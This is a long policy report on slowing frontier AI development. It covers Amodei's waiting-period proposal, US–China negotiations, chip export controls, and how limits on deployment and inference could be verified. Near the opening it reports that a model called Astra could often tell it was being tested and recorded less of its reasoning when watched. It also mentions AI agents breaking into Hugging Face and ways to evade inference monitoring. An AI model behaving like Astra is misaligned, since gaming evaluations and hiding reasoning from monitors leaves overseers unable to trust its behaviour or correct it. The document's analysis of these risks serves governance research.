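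A conditional limit has less of a downside if AI turns out to be safe, but it works only if somebody recognises the danger in time. OpenAI's experience with its model Astra suggests how hard that can be. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

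A rule that required proof of safety would have stopped that release, but one that required proof of danger would not have. Altman and Brockman's thresholds put the burden of proof on the developer, which is the safer choice, but the conditional treaty and Amodei's blocking power depend heavily on what officials do when the evidence is unclear.

### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of Anthropic's measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research.

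The waiting periods do more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also modelled them, with superintelligence as the end point:

| Wait before each new model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
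|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

During a wait, researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one, and this limits how much the wait can slow development. The two sets of estimates look consistent but are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

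These delays are all far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months, if the delay grew in proportion to the wait. The proposed law might allow that, since the agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step. Lifland sees some value in the practice and supports longer waits, but would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research than make progress depend on safety arguments (see the section on measurement).

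Some critics think the approach is too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, like MIRI, pictures a car in fog near a cliff, and compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so slowing down at home can't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

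The disagreement is about how hard alignment is. A few well-designed waits and a modest lead might provide enough time if alignment takes one or two years of careful work, but if it takes ten, Amodei's plan mostly postpones the problem. Nobody has good evidence on how long it will take.

### Who checks, and who gains

No outsider can confirm that Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety research during the 14 days. The company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the filing for its stock market listing. That filing is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. But it gives the length only as more than a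 month and doesn't show what Anthropic did with the time.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative questions how independent the evaluators are. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, as a possible evaluator. METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that a government chose and paid for would avoid both problems.

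Other critics ask who would profit from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Il Foglio describes a familiar tactic in which a company accepts a rule it can easily afford, then asks the state to impose it on competitors. The American Conservative expects the burden of such rules to stifle new companies.

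This objection has reasonable replies. The proposed law covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would escape it until they became serious competitors. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Amodei also says that no one should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone. Altman and Elon Musk, who both run competing AI companies, reacted favourably to the September essay, which suggests they don't think the proposal mainly helps Anthropic, though it could still help all three companies against everyone else. Anthropic's interests are a good reason for someone else to write the law, but they aren't evidence of whether a waiting period would work.

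Companies left to decide for themselves have a reason not to slow down, because one that does so alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as Rodriguez notes. Altman and Brockman concede that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies meet comparable standards.

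### Chip controls and China's consent

Amodei says that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He warns that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Beijing immediately noticed the tension between these positions. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

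The argument for the controls is that they protect the US lead, which a slowdown would reduce. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and train on similar data at lower cost. A US slowdown would therefore slow them too. If US companies held back each release for six more months, Chinese companies would wait six more months for new models to learn from. Limits on compute or automated research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that a US slowdown would slow China, and suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later.

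If that is right, the United States could begin without China's agreement but couldn't continue for long without it. A lead of six or seven months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants, and even the larger estimate only just reaches a year. After that, the plan would work only if China slowed down too.

The chip controls haven't ruled out talks. Less than two weeks after Beijing's rebuke, the two governments agreed to set up their AI dialogue, with the controls still in place. But China gives up little by joining a dialogue. Under a limit on development, it would have to accept second place while the United States continued to deny it the chips it needs to catch up. Export controls stalled the Swiss talks in 2024, and under Amodei's plan American negotiators couldn't offer any relief from them.

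## The case against binding limits

Opponents of a binding limit on AI disagree about much else. One group wants the United States and China to work together on safety without capping development. Another thinks a lead over China protects Americans better than a treaty could. The Chinese government says AI must stay under human control but objects to safety rules that would keep technology from China. These positions rest on different facts, so different evidence would undermine each of them, but people often treat them as one because, for now, they all lead to a world without caps.

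### Cooperation without caps

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to be a regular exchange in which each government explains, without bargaining, how it tests models and makes them safer. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to mean that each country adopts a precaution because it finds the precaution worthwhile, whether or not the other does the same. The first topics might be cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing models for anyone to download.

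MacCarthy and Schonander argue that if American officials used safety talks to press for restrictions on those open releases, Beijing would see a backdoor attempt to hold China back. An exchange avoids this because neither side asks the other for anything. Their model is the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In their account, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of the weapons. A rule like that needs no inspectors because neither side expects to gain by breaking it.

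However, parallel action can produce only the precautions that each side would take alone, and companies and governments say they can't slow down alone.

Sharing safety methods also carries a risk. Carnegie Endowment (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and suggests the United States would want even its adversaries to adopt it, but the effects of real techniques aren't known so precisely. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that "seatbelts and brakes" could also help the other side drive faster, because a government is more likely to trust a reliable model with strategically important work. American officials similarly feared that if they gave Pakistan permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state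 of readiness.

Even a modest exchange needs someone on each side with the authority to conduct it, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has an evaluator of frontier models with clear authority. In China, seven ministries and agencies have a stake in the subject, as do the armed forces.

Another option is to regulate who may use a model. In The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, suggests that companies could be required to verify customers' identities once a model's hacking ability passes a threshold. This would restrict deployment but not training. It can't work for models that people download and run themselves, though Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting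 overseas access to China's most advanced models.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University do want firm rules on what armed forces may leave to AI. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and they published their proposals shortly before the Washington summit in September. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson would let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't use the same words for different practices,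 which the Shenzhen understanding on military AI allows them to do.

They fear a war that starts by mistake. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and has only minutes to decide what to do. Jiang's proposed military hotline would let the first government say that the operation was an accident, or that it was still investigating.

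Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned how useful the existing military hotline is. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. She says nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A new hotline would be of little use in a crisis lasting minutes unless the officer who answered it had permission to speak.

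The red lines would also be hard to draw. Jiang (2026) notes that a cyberattack on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command systems. The two governments would therefore have to agree which satellites the rule protected, and both would be reluctant to tell a rival which ones carry their nuclear orders.

MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines and release restrictions might eventually enter the talks, once a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust. By that standard, a few years of frank exchanges, in which each side could reproduce the other's test results, would strengthen the case for a limit. Evidence that shared safety techniques had mainly improved Chinese military systems would weaken even the case for exchanges.

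Supporters of limits doubt there is time to build trust before negotiating, so they would use the same meetings to prepare. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the two governments draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, wants them to define in advance a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow frontier development. Neither step commits anyone to a cap now, so someone who wants only cooperation could accept both.

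### A lead over China as protection

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises talking to China but signing nothing. The institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that when nobody can check compliance, a limit holds back the country that obeys it and helps the one that cheats. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system openly, after its rivals had planned their fleets around the limits.

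The R Street Institute thinks AI would be even harder to police than warships, because it has no equivalent of tonnage. Counting a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, doesn't show how capable the model is, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

Supporters of limits have a good answer on tonnage, because MIRI's draft counts chips and FLOP, the closest measures AI has to a ship's tonnage, instead of parameters. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspectorate, so its failure is weak evidence against a treaty that has one. Supporters have a weaker answer on research, because inspectors would struggle to enforce the draft's ban on some work on algorithms. A reliable way to count chips and measure training would remove much of the institute's objection, but a party could still withdraw, as Japan did.

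Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a harder line in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They believe China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise without seeking its agreement, and building AI "as quickly as possible". Better verification probably wouldn't change their minds, since they think the underlying conflict is political, but evidence that Beijing had kept an agreement against its own interests might.

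They write that the computing time, models, engineers and electricity behind AI can't be inspected or capped, but the policy they prefer, denying China chips, depends on knowing where chips go. They also describe how poorly chips are tracked now. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Unlike a treaty, denial can tolerate some leaks and still slow China down, and it doesn't require access to Chinese territory. But if the United States can't track the chips it exports, it can't rely on denial for long either.

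Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants an agreement eventually. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he argued that China was about eight months behind the United States, too close to accept serious constraints, and that any agreement would be impossible to verify. He would tighten export controls until the gap reached eighteen or twenty-four months. China might then see American AI as a grave threat to its security and value negotiations that placed even modest constraints on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect cheating.

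This plan shows what would change McGuire's mind, but there is little evidence that it would work. The essay's main precedent is the 1963 US–Soviet agreements on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban, which McGuire attributes to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier. That precedent supports waiting for a crisis, which McGuire rejects as too dangerous, more than it supports widening a lead. The Soviet Union had largely caught up by 1972, when the two countries first limited their numbers of long-range missiles. If the United States were two years ahead, it might also see less reason to accept any constraint on itself.

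### Trump's change of tone

President Trump has already drawn that conclusion from a smaller lead. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The next day he phoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference, and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". After the Washington summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his reason for not opening American AI to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

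Trump sounded different in November. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he was also ready to work with Democrats on safeguards. His claim in the same interview that China has no guardrails was wrong, or at least exaggerated. Chinese authorities had published the third version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, although it only makes recommendations.

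News organisations disagree about what Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has "globalist" in place of "robust". The first wording would exclude strict domestic rules, but the second might still allow a deal between Washington and Beijing. A day later he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", as KJZZ reported.

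Trump has changed his tone more than his condition, which is that no rule may cause the United States to lose its lead. Proof that a limit would bind China equally would at least partly meet that condition. Domestic events may also have influenced him. KJZZ notes that the announcement came amid growing technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House cyber director.

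Supporters of limits reply that a lead doesn't protect against an AI system that its own developer can't control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an American company's models, and a longer lead over China wouldn't have stopped them. Supporters also doubt that the lead can last. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that export controls have slowed China's progress but argues that they only postpone the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI. After a visit to China, Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that the chip controls had failed and that the two countries needed an agreement on AI safety, according to The Wire China.

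### Beijing's position

Xi Jinping set out China's position in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring and early warning systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use about US technology controls. Under five principles from the ministry, all countries have "the right to AI development" and AI must not become "an instrument of hegemony". Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for any rules.

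Chinese officials have repeated both halves of this position since then. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's essay, and said the next day that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI from getting out of control. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) also quotes the ministry's view that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. On 30 September, four days after Trump ruled out brakes, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

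State media commentary is harsher. An editorial in Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, said that Amodei's true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" and that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Such editorials indicate how suspicious Beijing is willing to appear, but they aren't negotiating positions.

These official statements don't reject binding limits, but they offer none, with no ceiling on training and no invitation to inspectors. Even the meaning of "human control" is uncertain. DigiChina's *Forum*, published by a Stanford University project, points out that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control or cybersecurity, among other things. An American negotiator worried about runaway superintelligence and a Chinese official worried about political stability could both sign the same sentence and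 mean different things by it.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) offers the most optimistic reading. It collects statements going back to 2017, including a 2023 remark by China's ambassador to the UN that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes prominent Chinese scientists who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. These statements show that the concern isn't confined to American companies, and that an offer of talks on limits wouldn't come as a surprise. But the memo shows only one side of Beijing's position. It quotes Xi's July call for human control but leaves out his next sentence, about overstretching national security.

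McGuire reads the record very differently. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way.

Offering Beijing equal limits and some relief from chip controls would help show which reading is right. If unequal treatment is its real objection, Beijing should at least negotiate. But MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire, want to keep chip controls out of the safety talks, so neither plan would test this.

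China might still see equal limits on training as unequal. Under MIRI's draft, owners keep their chips and may run existing models on them. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, so the United States would probably remain far ahead in what it could do with existing models.

### The facts in dispute

The choice between these positions depends partly on political judgement, but also on several questions of fact:

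- How far ahead is the United States? In September 2026 Trump put the lead at a year or more, while McGuire had put it at eight months in the spring. In April Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". A short lead gives American companies little room to slow down alone and gives China more reason to keep racing.
- Does being first bring a lasting advantage? The Cipher Brief argues that AI has no single threshold that confers one. If AI that improves itself creates such a threshold, a small lead could become decisive.
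- How likely are developers to lose control of more capable systems? The higher the risk, the less a national lead is worth as protection.
- Can outsiders count chips, find hidden data centres and tell what the chips are doing? If they can't, a limit would hold back mainly the states that chose to obey it.
- Do shared safety methods make a rival's AI safer, or mainly more useful to its armed forces? The case for technical exchange depends on the balance.
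- Would China accept inspections in return for equal limits or more chips? No government has made the offer, and public speeches can't answer the question.

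## How a limit on deployment could be defined and measured

Most of the drafts described so far limit how models are made but leave people largely free to run them. Existing rules have the same gap. The EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code all tie their duties to the compute used in training, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern inference.

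A training cap alone has become less useful because developers can now get extra capability when a model runs. The model can attempt a problem hundreds of times, reason at length before answering, or work inside software that gives it tools and memory. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it used more compute at inference. A training cap of 10^25 FLOP would then not prevent that capability from being used.

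States could limit deployment in at least five ways: require approval before a model is released, ban particular uses or settings, require a waiting period before developers use a model internally, cap the chips or compute used to run models, or order developers to withdraw a model.

### Approval before release

A limit on deployment could bar developers from offering a model to the public until an authority has examined its test results, as some bills before the US Congress would require (see the section on safety tests). Compliance looks easy to observe, because anyone can see whether a company is selling access to a model, and a foreign government can buy access and run its own tests.

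But checks on public products would miss private deployments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research as examples of large private deployments. They add that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers, for instance by their internet addresses, and fake the results.

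Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from a member of the AI Futures Project. Such a company could obey an approval rule while using its new model to help build the next one. The post suggests that once models can nearly or fully automate AI research, companies should release them publicly before using them for that research. This would let outsiders see what the models can do and make power less concentrated.

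Rivals could use the released model to speed up their own research, which the post acknowledges may be the biggest drawback. Hackers would also get the model sooner. Releasing first makes more sense to someone who mainly fears a company losing control of its models than to someone who mainly fears a wave of cyberattacks in the next few months. An agreement could avoid the choice by requiring approval before a model's first use of any kind, but inspectors would then need access to the company.

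### Banned uses and settings

A ban on particular uses restricts what people can ask of a model, who can use it or where it can be deployed. It might forbid help with biological weapons or keep frontier models out of some military systems. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that operators declare an "inference plan" that identifies the model and the hardware, lists the permitted topics and sets a compute budget. Inspectors could then compare the plan with actual use.

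Normally only the operator sees the requests, and many contain private or secret information. Checking every one would also be slow. Harack and colleagues suggest that the operator save a record of each exchange, sealed with a cryptographic code so that nobody can alter it later. Inspectors would then pick a random sample to examine.

Sampling is good at detecting common violations. If one exchange in 10,000 broke the rule, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. But if a billion exchanges contained only ten violations, a sample of a million would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. Harack and colleagues warn that a small amount of use may be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, and sampling would probably miss use that rare.

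Some violations can't be recognised from the text alone. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software reads the same whether it comes from the owner's security team or a criminal. Rules about who can use a model have a similar problem. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two related models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

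### A wait before internal use

To check a waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law, inspectors would count the days between a model's completion and its first use in the company's own research. Few people outside the company can see either date, but employees can, and so could embedded evaluators with access to the logs. Harack and colleagues think suitably designed hardware could also prove which models a set of chips had ever loaded into memory, which would show whether a new model had run early.

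The clock is hard to define. Developers save and try out intermediate versions during training, and later rounds of training change a model that was supposedly finished. A company could start the clock at the end of pretraining and keep training the model for months while the clock ran. The company also has to run the model to test it, and an experiment on how a model reasons may be useful for both safety and capability.

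A new model could also influence research without any researcher using it. If it wrote training data for an older model, staff could use the improved older model throughout the wait. An effective rule would also have to cover the new model's output.

### A ceiling on inference

A ceiling would limit the total capacity for running models, whatever people used them for. Suppose an agreement let a country devote one million H100s to inference, and all of them ran a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning those used to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The usual estimate, which *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) also uses, is two FLOP per parameter per token. If the chips averaged 20 per cent of their peak speed and each AI agent produced 50 tokens a second:

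- One token would take 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 FLOP.
- One H100 would perform 0.2 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, enough for 1,000 tokens a second.
- Each chip could therefore run 20 agents, and a million chips could run 20 million.

The 20 per cent is an assumption, but a low figure is reasonable because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. The estimate also leaves out the compute an agent needs to read documents and code, so the real number could be well below 20 million. Changing one assumption at a time shows how loosely the ceiling controls the number of agents:

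| Change | Agents under the same ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million |
| Chips average 40 per cent of peak | 40 million |
| Software needs a third of the compute for the same work | 60 million |
| Model has 10 billion active parameters | 200 million |

After a threefold gain in efficiency, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 333,000 chips to get back to 20 million agents. Owners who had broken no rule would have to switch off two-thirds of their chips. If such gains came every year, as one estimate suggests they do for training, the parties would argue about lowering the ceiling every year. The number of agents is also a poor guide to danger, since 20 million agents answering customers' emails may be less dangerous than 20,000 doing AI research.

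A limit could be set in chips, FLOP or tokens, and each has a drawback. A limit in chips doesn't account for how heavily they are used. A limit in FLOP would need a trustworthy meter, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-chip metering good enough for regulators doesn't exist yet. Tokens are easier to measure. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record them for every request, mostly for billing. But a limit in tokens would encourage companies to use larger models, because a token from a large model counts the same as one from a small model.

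The drafters would also have to say whether the limit applies to each copy of a model or to all copies combined. Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for any one model would allow ten million of the agents in this example if it covered all copies combined. It would never affect them if it applied to each copy separately, because one agent uses only 10^13 FLOP per second.

### A duty to withdraw

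A duty to withdraw applies when new evidence shows that a model in use is too dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments in developers' own rules to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Inspectors would have to confirm that customers and staff had lost access and that nobody was running a copy elsewhere. Customers would notice within minutes if their access ended, but staff access and copies running elsewhere would be much harder to detect.

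The order against Anthropic is the closest thing to a real case. The company disabled both models late on Friday 12 June, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases, according to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). So a government can withdraw a frontier model within hours if one company runs it and obeys the order. But the order did not stop Anthropic from developing new models, and its wording still allowed American staff to use the existing ones.

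The case also had no agreed trigger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting on their report without a formal test or a threshold for danger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but the company also thinks that making a model completely immune to such workarounds is "probably impossible". A treaty that required withdrawal whenever someone got past a model's safeguards could therefore take every model off the market. The parties would need to specify how much harm a workaround must make possible before withdrawal is required, and whether the developer gets time to fix it first.

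### Where training ends and inference begins

If an agreement caps training but allows inference, inspectors have to tell the two apart, and chip monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts with that task. Small errors would matter, because 10,000 of the million chips in the example, running at 20 per cent of peak speed, could reach the draft's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in six days. A country could therefore break the cap by passing off training on 1 per cent of its chips as inference.

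Modern training methods make training and inference harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each task, a person or program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The improved model then writes the next batch. Writing the answers is inference, and Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that developers use the same software for it as for serving customers. In their tests, writing answers took 49 per cent of the time in each training step, or 58 per cent when the model reasoned at greater length. Other studies they cite report shares of 70, 85 and more than 90 per cent.

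Writing tokens makes up a much smaller share of the training run when measured in FLOP rather than chip-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) assigns two FLOP per parameter to writing each token and six to adjusting the model afterwards, plus another two if the developer compares the result with a reference model. Writing therefore accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of the FLOP. An agreement could classify most of the same run as inference if it measured chip-hours, but would classify most of it as training if it measured FLOP.

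Sometimes nearly all the work of training one model is inference by another model that never changes. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, researchers trained a small model to suggest ideas to a large one. Scoring the suggestions for a single problem took 1,024 answers from the large model, whose parameters stayed fixed. An inspector who watched only the large model would see ordinary use. Developers usually throw away the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a record of what the model has learned. A data centre licensed only for inference could therefore produce training material for another site.

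One remedy is to put all compute under a single limit. That removes the incentive to mislabel training, but it also restricts the everyday use that most drafts are meant to protect. Another is to count the compute used to generate the data towards the training total of any model trained on it. Inspectors would then need to know where the data came from.

Physical limits could also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text, but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together, so they would hinder a large conventional training run. They would hinder reinforcement learning less, because the text the trainer needs could still get out, although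 updated models would be slow to send back in. A later section discusses tools that try to recognise what chips are doing.

### Downloaded models and small devices

All five limits work best when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Once the company publishes the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can copy them and run the model without an account. No authority can then withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Harack and colleagues consider such changes nearly impossible to govern fully once copies have spread.

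The hardware can be modest. Willison (2026) wrote in November about running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. At 20 tokens a second, such a model needs about 10^12 FLOP per second, a thousandth of an H100's peak. Developers also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one, to make the models that fit on such machines more capable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this moves inference away from cloud companies, which could otherwise check their customers' identities.

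A ceiling on data centres still limits very large deployments, such as running millions of agents on AI research. It does little against a small group with a capable model. On the assumptions above, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered could run 320 agents. Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and if their model was the size of the one in the example, they would have needed only about 35 chips.

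States could try to keep future models from spreading. Scher and Thiergart propose securing the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that building closely, while Harack and colleagues suggest that monitored chips might run only models they can identify. But neither measure would recover a model that people have already downloaded. A ban on new open releases would also heavily affect China, whose companies publish many of the best open models, and would add to the suspicion in Beijing that MacCarthy and Schonander describe.

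### How soon the limits could be checked

Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, including usage records, limits on request rates and off-switches, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. But the methods assume that the company running the model is honest. An international agreement has to deal with capable states that run their own models, and Ansari rated none of the methods adequate against such a state, because it would control the records as well.

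Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that states could eventually check compliance with a wide range of rules on large deployments, including a halt to a model's deployment. They define a large deployment as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. The checks would combine chip security features, devices attached to the chips, and information from staff and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, but the technical methods need substantial further research because they could probably still be beaten. The study mostly leaves out small deployments, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when few copies are running.

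Harack and colleagues also find deployment harder to govern than development. They judge that states couldn't verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after governments put in about five years of serious effort, perhaps less. That work would include building special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust.

They are much less optimistic about mobile and military devices, and rate the possibility of verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years. An inspector would have to examine a weapon closely enough to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, and its owner could install different software the next day. Even if inspectors confirmed that a drone's own AI couldn't fire, a remote system could send the command. This would make the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen especially hard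 to check, because it concerns a person's role in a military operation.

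## Whether AI chips can be tracked from factory to data centre

A limit on compute depends on counting chips, which is easiest when they are new because a few factories make almost all the advanced ones. A chip may then pass through several companies and countries before it reaches a data centre, and nobody keeps a complete record of where the chips end up.

### From the factory to the server

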